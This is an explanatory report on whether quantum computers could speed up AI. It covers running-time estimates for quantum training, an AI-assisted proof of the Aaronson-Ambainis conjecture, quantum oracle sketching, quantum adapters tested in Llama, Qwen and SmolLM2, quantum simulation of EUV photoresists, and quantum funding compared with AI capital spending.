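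- **Dissipation.** The errors from ignoring long products have to shrink from step to step. In the simplest case, this means that the training error curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Real networks usually have flat and downward-curving directions too. Liu and colleagues offer a version for such cases, but its cost rises with the square of the number of steps.
- **Small learning rates.** The linear equations leave out corrections that grow quickly with the size of each update.
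- **Cheap loading.** If nearly all the starting weights are zero, the computer can load them without QRAM.
- **Sparse readout.** Repeated measurements first show which weights are largest, and further runs then estimate their values. The number of runs rises with the cube of the number of weights, so only a small, fixed number can be read efficiently.

### How long the method would take

Wolf and colleagues, most of them at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, estimate the running time in three comparisons, each more complete than the last. A Bavarian programme that supports quantum technology funded the work, so they had no obvious incentive to reach a negative result.

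The comparison uses ResNet, an image-recognition network, over a stretch of 100 training steps with 2,048 images per step. In the main case, the quantum computer has to return only 100 nonzero weights. It performs 100 million logical operations a second, and the ordinary processor performs a billion operations a second.

| What they compare | Parameters at the crossover | Time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
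| The quantum and ordinary solvers for the enlarged system | 10^3 | 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) |
| The same, with loading and readout for the quantum computer | 10^6 | 10^19 seconds (about 300 billion years) |
| The full quantum method and ordinary gradient descent | about 10^21 | over 10^20 seconds (3 trillion years) |

In the first comparison, the quantum computer becomes faster at a very small size because the ordinary solver's work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. But nobody would train a network with that solver, and training a network with 1,000 parameters takes far less than 30 years.

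The second comparison includes the time needed to read out the answer. For 100 weights with an error of 1%, the quantum computer has to repeat the calculation about 10 billion times. For 10,000 weights, the crossover moves to 10^8 parameters and 10^29 seconds.

Only the third matters to developers. Before the quantum computer can start, an ordinary computer has to calculate the gradient for every parameter, and the computation this takes grows just as fast as in ordinary training. The quantum method calculates the gradient once every 100 steps instead of at every step, so at these settings it could never be more than about 100 times faster, however large the model. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the full method becomes faster only above 10^20 parameters and 10^19 seconds.

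The result depends heavily on how many weights are nonzero. If 10% are, the quantum method never catches up in either the second or the third comparison. It can catch up only if the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the fifth root of the model's size, which is about 250 for a trillion parameters. If the number grows very slowly, for example with the logarithm of the model's size, the crossover comes somewhat sooner than in the table.

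Wolf and colleagues also note that they based their estimate on a slower solver than the one Liu and colleagues use, because nobody has published a comparably detailed hardware estimate for the faster one. At the settings they chose, the faster solver might cut the quantum computer's work by a factor of about 400,000, if its other overheads were similar. By their formulas, this would lower the crossover to around 10^15 parameters, where the calculation would take more than 10 million years.

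But their ordinary processor is also very slow. An H100 is rated at about two million times its speed. Using one would raise the crossover back up by roughly that factor, to more than 10^21 parameters, so the two corrections almost cancel out. Using tens of thousands of processors together would raise it further.

Several other assumptions favour the quantum computer. The estimate leaves out the work of producing some of the special states needed for error-corrected calculation, as well as measurements that return nothing useful. The comparison also doesn't account for ordinary training returning every weight, while the quantum method returns only 100. A full run of DeepSeek V3, at an estimated 235,000 steps, would consist of 2,350 such stretches, each with its own preparation and readout.

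### A proof about where large speedups can occur

Someone may still invent a better quantum algorithm for training, and a mathematical result announced on 6 November 2026 gives some guidance on where to look. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) settles a question that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis raised about when quantum computers can have an exponential advantage.

The result concerns how often an algorithm has to read its input. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and reads the string T times. For almost all strings, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the probability that the quantum one will answer yes by reading a number of bits that grows only as a fixed power of T. The reduction in reads therefore can't be exponential unless the input has some special structure, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm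 uses.

The quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. Turturean shows that if such a polynomial varies at all, flipping some single bit must change its value noticeably on average. The ordinary algorithm reads that bit, looks for the next influential one, and continues until the remaining bits hardly matter. It needs at most (4T)^8 / (ε^14 × δ^8) reads, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the share of strings on which it may fail. If both are 10%, this limit exceeds 10^26 reads even for T = 1, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to replace a quantum computer.

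AI models produced the mathematics. Turturean, who works at a company called Physical Superintelligence, built a system that ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof has had unusually thorough checking for something so new:

- Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof, has accepted the main theorem about polynomials. The consequences for quantum algorithms follow from an argument that Aaronson and Ambainis published earlier.
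- Four researchers at MIT and Stanford worked through the proof and wrote their own version. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, say that neither company paid them, although they used Anthropic's public models in their work.
- Aaronson considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which retells a TechCrunch article.

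It had not yet been through standard peer review when Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reported it.

The theorem leaves open whether quantum computers could speed up training. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that it limits how often a computer reads its input, not the total time it spends calculating. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc and colleagues point out that the corresponding claim for search problems is false, because researchers have found a search problem with an exponential quantum advantage on random data. Training is closer to a search, since the aim is to find good weights. Training data are also far from random, since text, images and computer programs are full of patterns that models can learn.

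Still, the proof weakens the idea that a quantum computer would be exponentially faster at AI just because it handles many possibilities at once. Supporters need to name a structure in language or neural networks that a quantum algorithm can use. Shor's algorithm relies on a precise periodic pattern, and none of the training proposals above identifies anything comparable in text.

Smaller speedups remain possible. Microsoft (2020) reported a proof that, for unstructured problems, the number of reads can fall to its fourth root at best. If someone found a training algorithm that reduced total work that much, the crossover point at a slowdown of 10^13 would be about 2 × 10^17, compared with 10^26 for a square root.

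### What would make quantum training worthwhile

For matrix multiplication to break even at today's sizes through better hardware alone, the slowdown would have to fall by a factor of about 600 million. This would take 29 years if quantum computers doubled their work per dollar every year relative to graphics processors. Graphics processors already improve by about 50% a year, so quantum computers would have to improve about threefold a year to keep that pace.

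The gap would close sooner if graphics processors stopped improving or light-based quantum computers proved much faster, although optical or brain-inspired chips might then replace graphics processors. Two other quantum designs look less helpful on current figures. Trapped-ion machines make fewer errors than superconducting ones but are about 1,000 times slower, and neutral-atom machines are cheaper to rent but about 10 times slower.

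An exponential speedup would need much less from the hardware. With working QRAM for a trillion items, a 400-fold reduction in the slowdown might be enough to make some data-sorting tasks worthwhile. Training would also require removing the two bottlenecks that Wolf and colleagues identify: calculating a gradient for every parameter and reading out the results. A quantum computer could avoid the gradient bottleneck if the network followed a compact rule for generating each term as needed, but ordinary dense networks have no such rule. Removing the readout bottleneck would take a much more efficient measurement method or a training process that could use partial answers.

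Running many quantum solvers in parallel would help with the repeated measurements. Better algorithms could also reduce the computation each run needs, as they have already done by several orders of magnitude in quantum chemistry.

Instead of trying to speed up ordinary networks, researchers could train quantum ones, whose layers are adjustable quantum operations. Some of these run on today's error-prone machines. But as such networks grow, the signal for adjusting them often becomes too faint to use, a problem known as a barren plateau. Gundlach and colleagues report that many quantum networks have shown no advantage over ordinary ones in careful comparisons so far. The tests have been small because ordinary computers can simulate only a limited number of qubits, so they don't show how a large quantum network would perform.

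## What quantum computers have done with ordinary data and language models

Loading ordinary data and reading out the answer are two of the main obstacles to quantum training. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, avoid both for a few simple machine-learning tasks, without QRAM. They prove that a small quantum computer can do these tasks with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer needs. This is the proof Zhao described on the Quantum Frontiers blog, and it is the best recent support for the view that quantum computers will help AI. Four of the seven authors have ties to Google's quantum computing group, which would benefit from a new use for its machines.

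### How quantum oracle sketching works

Many quantum algorithms rely on an oracle, an operation that applies the data to every item in a superposition at once. In Grover's algorithm, the oracle is the test that flips the sign of the correct item's amplitude. QRAM would make this possible by storing all the data. Quantum oracle sketching instead builds the oracle from data that arrive one item at a time:

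1. The computer receives a randomly chosen item and its label, such as "item 3, yes".
2. If the label is "yes", the computer turns that item's amplitude by a small angle. An amplitude has a direction as well as a size, and a turn of 180 degrees makes it negative.
3. The computer discards the item and takes the next one.
4. After many samples, every item has come up about equally often. The small turns for each "yes" item add up to about 180 degrees, so its sign has flipped.

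With four items and 4,000 samples, each item comes up about 1,000 times, so each turn should be 0.18 degrees. An item that happens to come up 1,030 times ends at 185.4 degrees instead of 180. More samples make these errors smaller. For N items and an error of ε, the method needs about N/ε samples. With a trillion items and an error of 1%, that is 10^14 samples, or about 100 per item.

An algorithm that uses the oracle Q times needs fresh samples each time, and each use has to be more accurate to keep the total error down. The number of samples therefore grows to about N × Q²/ε, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general. As a result, oracle sketching only suits algorithms that use the oracle a few times. It is useless for a Grover search, which uses the oracle about √N times and would need around N² samples, when an ordinary computer could just read the list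 once.

To read out the answer, the quantum computer prepares the solution repeatedly and measures it in many random ways. An ordinary computer turns the results into a small model that can classify new examples on ordinary chips. The method works because each example involves only a few features. A film review, for instance, uses a small part of the English vocabulary, so classifying it doesn't require reading out the weight of every word.

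### What the proof covers

The proof applies to three tasks:

- solving large systems of linear equations;
- sorting items into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews;
- finding the direction in which a dataset varies most, which biologists use to tell cell types apart.

For a system of N equations, the quantum computer's size grows only with a power of log N, and the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to N. With the same samples, an ordinary computer fails if its memory grows more slowly than about N^0.99. The results for the other two tasks are similar. Unlike the quantum advantage of Shor's algorithm, this one doesn't depend on nobody finding a faster method for ordinary computers.

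The proof uses datasets whose useful information is spread across many blocks of about N samples each. An ordinary computer has to combine information from different blocks, but it can carry only what fits in its memory from one block to the next. With S bits of memory and M samples, it can carry at most about S × M/N bits in total. In the hardest cases, the task requires carrying almost N bits, while the quantum computer needs only a few uses of the oracle and so about N samples. To succeed with that many samples, the ordinary computer needs almost N bits of memory.

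Zhao and colleagues also consider data that keep changing while the underlying pattern stays the same. An ordinary computer with too little memory would then need vastly more samples, because the old and new data are no longer consistent with each other.

But an ordinary computer that can store all the data can do these tasks in comparable time, and possibly faster because its operations are quicker. AI developers can store their training text on a few disks. The method looks more useful for particle colliders and sky surveys, which Zhao and colleagues cite as experiments that produce enormous volumes of data.

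All three tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. They use linear methods, in which each feature has a fixed weight, while a language model passes text through many layers of nonlinear calculations. The data must meet conditions similar to those for HHL, such as having few nonzero entries. Zhao and colleagues expect to extend the method to large-scale optimization, but they don't prove an advantage for neural networks.

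### The tests on real data

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. They estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 60 logical qubits could match the accuracy of ordinary methods that use about 10,000 times as much memory when they process data as it arrives, and about a million times as much when they store the dataset.

The comparison counts one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each. That is less than 2% of the memory in a high-end phone, while 60 logical qubits would require many thousands of physical ones. The saving would be useful only for much larger datasets.

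Nobody has run these tests on a quantum computer, or even simulated the full 60-qubit circuits. Zhao and colleagues predicted the accuracy from their mathematical guarantees. They also gave every method as many samples and as much time as it needed, so the tests don't measure speed.

Someone might still find an ordinary method that needs little memory on real data. The theorem shows that no such method can work on every dataset that meets the conditions. But its proof relies on specially constructed hard cases, and film reviews may be easier. Zhao and colleagues left comparisons with methods designed for particular datasets to future work.

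Other theorists are pursuing the same kind of advantage, as in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (2026). Saving memory can require an enormous number of samples. For one task involving linear equations with N unknowns, the quantum method in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) needs very few qubits but more than N³ samples. With a million unknowns, that is over 10^18 samples, which would take more than 30,000 years to read at a million a second.

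### How long the data would take to load

Oracle sketching spends most of its time taking in data. If a quantum computer did a million operations a second and needed only one per token, taking in 10^13 tokens would take about 116 days, longer than a typical 90-day training run. At the 20,000 operations a second that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for current hardware after error correction, the same data would take 16 years.

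One operation per token is too optimistic, because numbering 10^13 items takes more than 40 qubits and rotating the amplitude of just one item involves all of them. The table assumes 100 operations for each rotation. The last row also assumes that the computer processes each token 100 times, which gives an error of about 1% for a single use of the oracle.

| Work per token | At 1 million operations a second | At 100 million operations a second |
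|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 100 operations | 32 years | 116 days |
| 100 operations, each token seen 100 times | 3,200 years | 32 years |

The small turns can happen in any order, so a larger quantum computer might do many of them at once. Zhao and colleagues think this could greatly shorten the running time, but they haven't yet calculated the total for a real circuit. Even a fast machine would produce only a simple classifier from these tokens, not a language model.

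### A quantum adapter for Llama

Researchers have also put small quantum circuits into existing AI models. Training almost any extra parameters can improve a model, so these circuits need to be compared with ordinary additions of the same size. In Multiverse Computing's *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (2024), for example, rewriting part of a language model as quantum circuits neither improved nor worsened it. The model improved only when the researchers trained an extra component with 288 parameters, which lowered perplexity by about 0.25%.

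Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, describe the experiment behind Multiverse's claim of a first "quantum enhancement" of a production-scale language model. They added an adapter to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters:

1. For each token, the adapter receives 4,096 numbers and splits them into 1,024 groups of four.
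2. Each group sets the four amplitudes of two qubits.
3. A quantum operation with six trained parameters mixes the amplitudes.
4. An IBM processor repeats this 8,192 times, and the frequency of each result gives the size of each output. The measurements don't reveal signs, so the adapter reuses the signs of the inputs.
5. An ordinary computer runs the rest of the model.

The researchers trained the adapter's 6,144 parameters on ordinary computers. Perplexity fell 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. They also calculated this on ordinary computers, because the full test would have cost too much on quantum hardware. With simulated noise, perplexity was 8.759. They ran individual examples on the IBM processor, including two multiple-choice questions that the original model had answered incorrectly. Scores on standard knowledge tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

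The processor took just over 3 minutes to handle the first token and 4 hours 24 minutes for a whole sequence, which at that rate is about 83 tokens. Mixing four numbers takes 16 multiplications, so an ordinary chip could do the adapter's work for each token with about 16,000 multiplications, in a tiny fraction of a second. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary computers can simulate the circuits, and they claim no computational advantage.

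The paper reports no test of an ordinary adapter with 6,144 parameters on Llama. The only ordinary adapter it reports had 16.8 million parameters and lowered perplexity by 3.3%. Some of the quantum adapter's gain may also come from its training data, because English Wikipedia made up 22% of the training text and the perplexity test uses Wikipedia articles. The original Llama received no such extra training.

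Their experiments on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, allow a fairer comparison. They first compressed the model, which raised its perplexity to 35.31, and then added either ordinary matrices or matrices that a quantum computer could in principle apply. These are the results when both additions have roughly the same number of parameters:

| Parameters added | Perplexity with ordinary matrices | Perplexity with quantum-compatible matrices |
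|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 million | 34.23 | 34.38 |
| About 1 million | 33.79 | 34.01 |
| About 2 million | 33.25 | 33.50 |
| About 4 million | 32.47 | 32.88 |
| About 8 million | 31.37 | 32.14 |

At every size, the ordinary matrices had lower perplexity than quantum-compatible matrices of the same dimensions, although the quantum-compatible ones need about half as many parameters, as Aizpurua and colleagues emphasize. Each quantum-compatible matrix in the table needs at least three qubits, and using three qubits raised perplexity to 1,189 under the simulated noise of IBM's current processor.

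Aizpurua and colleagues expect larger circuits to be more useful. A ten-qubit circuit with about 2,000 adjustable settings can perform an operation that would take about 524,000 parameters to write out in full. But an ordinary computer can store the same 2,000 settings and easily simulate ten qubits. Needing fewer parameters would favor a quantum computer only for circuits too large to simulate, and nobody has shown that those would improve a language model.

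### Replacing part of a larger model

A later experiment, reported in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026), did include an equally small ordinary network. The researchers replaced eight of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with a single module of 145,281 parameters built around 32 circuits of eight qubits each. This cut the model's size by 16% and raised perplexity by 0.9%.

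The result is weaker evidence about quantum circuits than it seems, because the middle layers of a large language model are partly redundant. Deleting one of them without replacing it raised perplexity only from 8.672 to 8.791. Also, about 90% of the module's parameters are in an ordinary calculation that combines the circuits' measurements.

Amoussou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an early layer that matters much more to the model:

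| What replaced the layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original layer kept | 8.67 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| Module without its quantum circuits or the calculation that combines their measurements | 12.79 |
| Full quantum module | 9.31 |
| Ordinary neural network of about the same size | 9.01 |

The circuits and the calculation that combines their measurements were clearly useful, but the ordinary network had lower perplexity in all but one of the study's comparisons, usually by a few percent. It also reduced model size by nearly the same amount.

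The researchers then tried modules without entanglement (the quantum links between qubits) and modules whose circuits stayed at random settings. Both had lower perplexity than the full module, although each result comes from only one or two training runs. Without entanglement, each qubit acts separately and is trivial for an ordinary computer to simulate.

Amoussou and colleagues trained the quantum module on ordinary computers, then ran its circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor, including for two short pieces of generated text. They claim no quantum advantage. Several of them work at Multiverse, so they had no commercial reason to play down the module.

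### Accuracy and energy in quantum fine-tuning

Flöther and colleagues rated fine-tuning the most promising use of quantum computers in language models, and Flöther helped test it with the hardware company IonQ. In *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models*, Knitter, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a quantum circuit to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary language model turned each sentence into numbers, an ordinary layer reduced them to one number per qubit, and the circuit's output determined the classification. They trained everything in simulation and ran the trained circuit on one of IonQ's trapped-ion computers.

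With 18 qubits, the quantum computer classified 90.8% of 250 sentences correctly. A filter for noisy measurements raised this to 91.2%, but the researchers chose the filter's settings using the same 250 sentences. The better of two standard non-quantum classifiers scored 89.56%. The quantum computer's lead is three or four sentences, which is within the standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The study didn't test an ordinary neural network of the same size as the quantum circuit.

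Knitter and colleagues also measured energy use with 10 to 28 qubits. The quantum computer's energy use grew in proportion to the number of qubits, while a graphics processor simulating the same circuit used roughly twice as much energy with each extra qubit. They extrapolate that the quantum computer would use less energy than the graphics processor above about 34 qubits.

But an ordinary classifier can label a film review without simulating a quantum circuit, using fewer than a thousand multiplications once the language model has processed the sentence. By the study's rough figures for power and gate times, the 18-qubit circuit would use at least 0.06 kilowatt-hours per sentence, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for six hours. That estimate assumes 600 measurements per sentence, as in the energy test, but the accuracy test used 20,000 at this size.

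The researchers describe full simulation as a worst case for ordinary computers. Circuits this shallow can also be simulated with tensor networks, which takes less computation. The researchers leave a detailed experimental comparison to future work.

### Quantum layers in a model that reads images

In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) added simulated quantum layers to a model with about 0.9 billion parameters. The model classified statements about the positions of objects in a picture as true or false. The best version reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.4% when the researchers trained the whole model without a quantum layer.

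That version was the best of 16 that the researchers trained in the same way, varying the circuit and where they placed it. The other 15 scored between 78.2% and 79.2% and averaged 78.7%. LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, scored 79.0% without a quantum layer. The gain may therefore be partly luck, especially since the researchers trained each version only once and used the same examples to pick the best version and to score it.

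They didn't test an ordinary layer of the same size in the same place. LoRA added about 541,000 parameters, far more than the quantum layer did, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The quantum layer also includes ordinary calculations that compress the data into four or eight numbers for the circuit and then expand the results. Without a matched ordinary layer, nobody can tell whether the circuit or these calculations produced the gain.

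The training times don't show a quantum speedup either. Training took 3.2 to 7.2 hours with an added quantum layer and 6.6 hours without one, but the researchers stopped the quantum versions after two rounds without improvement and the ordinary model after five. All the training ran on a graphics processor, so the times don't measure the speed of a quantum computer.

### Quantum-inspired compression

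*Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines quantum-inspired models as entirely non-quantum models whose structure or training method comes from quantum information theory. One example is Multiverse's compression software, CompactifAI, which uses tensor networks to store a model's large matrices with fewer numbers.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. To compress it with a simple tensor network:

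1. Divide the matrix into a 64-by-64 arrangement of blocks, each with 64 rows and columns.
2. Find 100 patterns of 64 by 64 numbers that can be combined to approximate every block.
3. For each pattern, store the pattern itself and another 64-by-64 grid that records how strongly it appears in each block.

This takes 100 × 2 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers, about a twentieth of the original. Using more patterns makes the approximation more accurate but saves less memory. Physicists developed the method because many quantum systems have parts that are only weakly linked, so a few patterns can describe these systems well.

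Compression can reduce the computing power a model needs to run and so free some chips for training. But this gain comes from ordinary software, so it isn't evidence that quantum hardware would help. If anything, tensor networks work best where quantum hardware is least needed, because the entanglement there is weak enough for an ordinary computer to handle.

The same applies when researchers study a quantum algorithm and find an ordinary one that does nearly as well, as they did with film recommendations. Ji and colleagues call this dequantization and note that an apparent quantum advantage can disappear when the ordinary algorithm has comparable access to the data. In such cases, quantum research improves ordinary software and weakens the case for quantum hardware.

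The compression also has to compete with simpler methods, such as storing each parameter in fewer bits. In the SmolLM2 experiment, CompactifAI reduced the model from 135 million to 94.8 million parameters, but perplexity rose from 24.10 to 35.31. The best-performing quantum-compatible matrices lowered it to 29.94 but added 39.8 million parameters, so the resulting model was about as large as the original and still made worse predictions.

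## Whether quantum investment could help AI indirectly or draw resources from it

Frontier AI runs on chips, so a quantum computer that helped engineers make better chips could speed up AI without running any part of a model. Companies are already working on one such use, in the chemistry of printing circuits.

### Simulating the film that chipmakers print on

Chipmakers print the finest parts of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film called a photoresist and project the circuit pattern onto it. The light changes how easily the film dissolves, so they can then dissolve part of it and leave the rest as a stencil.

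Each particle of EUV light has enough energy to knock electrons out of the film's molecules. Those electrons knock others loose, and together they alter the film beyond the spot where the light landed. This blurs the edges of the pattern and limits how small the circuits can be.

In *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026), Kharazi, Fomichev and colleagues designed quantum algorithms to calculate how strongly a molecule absorbs EUV light and how much energy the ejected electrons carry, both of which affect the blur. They work at Xanadu, which builds quantum computers that use light, and at Mitsubishi Chemical, which sells chip materials. Both companies would gain if the method worked.

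The standard method on ordinary computers is density functional theory (DFT), which uses the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking how each one affects the others. For one iodine-containing molecule, DFT-based simulations missed a strong group of low-energy electrons that experiments had detected. Kharazi and colleagues estimated what a quantum computer would need to simulate the same molecule. The running times below assume that the computer performs one gate at a time and count only the gates that require the most resources under error correction.

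| | Light absorption | Energy of ejected electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 200 | Several thousand |
| Gates per run | 10^9 | At least 10^14 |
| Runs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total time at 1 million gates a second | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| Total time at 100 million gates a second | 3 hours | 320 years |

The absorption calculation would be practical on a good fault-tolerant machine. The other calculation would need thousands of machines in parallel, because a single run takes 12 days even at 100 million gates a second.

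The quantum computer would also do only part of the job, because an ordinary program would still have to calculate from the electron energies how the shower spreads through the film. Once chemists have made a molecule, they can measure those energies in a laboratory, which is how they know that DFT got them wrong. The main benefit would therefore be ranking molecules before anyone makes them.

Evertiq's *Xanadu, Mitsubishi Chemical to develop quantum algorithms for EUV lithography* (2025) reported the start of the project in July 2025. Bailey's *Xanadu and Mitsubishi Chemical advance quantum computing collaboration for semiconductor manufacturing* reports that a second phase has Canadian and Japanese public support. Its goal is to have software ready when fault-tolerant quantum computers are.

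Other researchers are studying resists that contain tin, which absorbs EUV light well. *Scaling a CUDA-Q GQE + QSCI pipeline to 40 qubits* (2026) simulates the reaction that makes them work, in which the light weakens a tin–carbon bond until it breaks. Standard DFT starts from a single arrangement of electrons, but several arrangements matter when a bond breaks.

The study uses 22 to 44 qubits. At 8 bytes per amplitude, a full description of 40 qubits takes about 9 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 31 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors. A full description of 44 qubits would need about 490 processors. An AI developer has far more than that, so problems of this size don't require a quantum computer. Keio University reports that its group, which includes Mitsubishi Chemical and the resist maker JSR, has run simplified models on real quantum hardware using up to 32 qubits.

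Mitsubishi Chemical's Qi Gao says in *量子计算借力AI加速落地，已经有公司开始用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, that the company hopes to start using quantum computing in production by early 2027, beginning with chip materials. But he says the algorithms for metal-oxide resists, which include the tin-based ones, need another two years of development.

Mitsubishi Chemical already has a tin resist, from its subsidiary Gelest. The company's *Engineering the Materials Behind Semiconductor's Next Leap* (2026) calls the resist ready for commercialization and says newer versions need up to 46% less light. Impurities in the tin compounds were a long-standing problem, and Gelest needed a very sensitive magnetic-resonance test to deal with them. The company's account of the resist's development doesn't mention a quantum computer, and simulating the electrons in a pure molecule wouldn't have removed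 the impurities.

### How long a new material takes to reach a chip

The rest of the process can be slow, as it has been for tin resists. Inpria, which pioneered metal-oxide resists for EUV, spun out of Oregon State University in 2007. JSR bought the company in 2021 and planned a factory in South Korea for 2026 (JSR, 2024). Tom's Hardware expected mass production there to begin that year, 19 years after Inpria's founding, for memory chips from Samsung and SK hynix. Metal-oxide resists have still struggled to win a large share of the EUV market (Lapedus, *The Latest News In Lithography*).

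The equipment maker Lam Research moved faster. In 2020 it introduced a resist that goes on dry, and a leading memory manufacturer later chose it for its most advanced chips, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Accelerating production of next-generation DRAM*. Tom's Hardware dates the choice to January 2025, about five years after the resist was introduced, but Lam must have done some of the research before 2020.

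NIST's *CHIPS AI/AE for Rapid, Industry-informed Sustainable Semiconductor Materials and Processes (CARISSMA) Competition*, a 2024 funding notice from the US standards institute, says new chip materials can take "years, even decades" to deploy. It quotes the industry's estimates for replacing PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals: 3 to 4 years if a suitable substitute exists, 3 to 15 years if factories have to change their tools or processes, and up to 25 years for a new chemical.

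A reasonable estimate is therefore 5 to 20 years from a promising molecule to a chip in production. Simulation would shorten only the search for the molecule. If the whole process takes ten years, including two for the search, and a quantum computer halves the search time, the resist would arrive one year sooner. AI would gain less than a year, because chips also depend on many other materials and machines.

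The improvement could still be valuable. If an EUV machine spends half its time exposing wafers, a resist that needs 46% less light would let it process about 30% more wafers. This would increase the supply of AI chips only if the bottleneck were EUV machines, rather than memory or packaging capacity.

Quantum simulation also competes with other ways of finding new materials. NIST offered about $100 million for laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, aiming to get new materials into industrial testing within five years. Its notice describes an earlier automated project that picked 21 promising materials from more than 150,000 candidates. If such laboratories speed up the search, quantum computers will save less time.

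### Chemistry data for AI models

Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum computers to supply more accurate training data for scientific AI. Judging by the resist calculations, one machine running at 1 million gates a second would produce about 30 absorption values a year. At 100 million gates a second, it would produce about 3,000 a year, so a million values would take more than 300 years.

Ordinary simulations are less accurate for difficult molecules but much easier to produce in bulk. A sensible approach would be to train a model on many ordinary calculations and then correct it with a few accurate ones from a quantum computer. For molecules that density functional theory (DFT) already handles well, the quantum results would add little.

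Medical researchers divide the work in a similar way. Lara Jehi of the Cleveland Clinic, also quoted by CBINEWS, describes using ordinary computers to find the parts of a large molecule where accuracy matters most, then simulating only those parts on a quantum computer. In May 2026, a team from IBM, the clinic and the Japanese institute RIKEN modelled a protein complex of 12,635 atoms with two quantum computers and two supercomputers, according to S&P Global (2026). Jehi says ordinary computing could not have done the same analysis. But the atom count covers the work of all four machines, so it doesn't show how much the quantum computers contributed. She also says clinical use would require models of about a million atoms.

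A general model would gain much less from this data than a chemistry model would. A million results at 100 tokens each would come to 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set. The data might help the model answer some chemistry questions, but would be unlikely to improve its programming or AI research. The model could also get the same benefit by calling a specialised chemistry model.

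Developers could instead use a quantum computer to check a model's answers to chemistry problems during reinforcement learning. This would also be slow, since at three hours per check, 10,000 checks would take more than three years on one machine.

Quantum computers might also speed up the scientific models themselves. The University of Waterloo article *Using quantum algorithms to speed up generative artificial intelligence* describes a 2024 paper by Pooya Ronagh and Arsalan Motamedi. They found larger speedups for problems with repeating patterns, such as the angles between bonds in a molecule, which repeat after a full turn. Despite the article's title, Ronagh says the result does not apply to "the typical generative AI problems in computer vision and speech".

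### Parts that quantum computers share with AI hardware

Quantum companies buy lasers, optical components, refrigeration equipment and qubit-control electronics. If their spending made these products better or cheaper, AI developers might benefit too.

Optical components are the quantum computing technology most likely to be useful for AI, because data centres already use light to connect racks of chips. PsiQuantum, in which AMD plans to invest, computes with light and needs many such components. Refrigeration and qubit control are less promising, because AI chips don't run near absolute zero and have no qubits.

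*State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026), by the industry association Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), describes the quantum supply chain as "custom, fragile, and increasingly strategic". Companies keep redesigning their machines, and the parts have no common standards yet. A part custom-made for one quantum machine is unlikely to suit a data centre without further work.

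QED-C gives no example of a component that AI hardware makers adopted from quantum computers, though such cases may exist. Its regional analysis describes quantum work in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region as closely tied to the existing chip and telecommunications industries, which suggests that these industries help quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI hardware.

The quantum computing market is also much smaller than the market for AI data centres. QED-C puts it at $1.4 billion in 2025. A supplier of optical parts therefore has much more to gain from designing for AI data centres, and a quantum company can then buy those parts. The clearest spillovers from quantum research to AI so far are in software, such as tensor-network compression.

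### How much money goes into quantum technology

Quantum companies raised $4.9 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to QED-C figures reported in The Quantum Insider's *Global Quantum Computing Market to Double by 2028* (2026). Governments promised $12.7 billion in new funding that year, according to *A banner year for quantum* by SRI, the research institute that manages QED-C. This government funding was up 310% from 2024 (PostQuantum, 2026), which implies about $3.1 billion that year.

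By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of that went into AI, but the total leaves out OpenAI, xAI and every Chinese company.

| Quantum funding | Amount | Compared with the four companies' $410 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, 2025 | $4.9 billion | 1.2% |
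| New government commitments, 2025 | $12.7 billion | 3.1% |
| The same commitments, if spread over five years | $2.5 billion a year | 0.6% |
| All public commitments up to the end of 2025 | $56.7 billion | 14% |

The third row is the fairest comparison for public money because governments usually fund quantum research through programmes that last several years. The five-year period is an assumption. The quantum figures also include sensors and other non-computing technologies.

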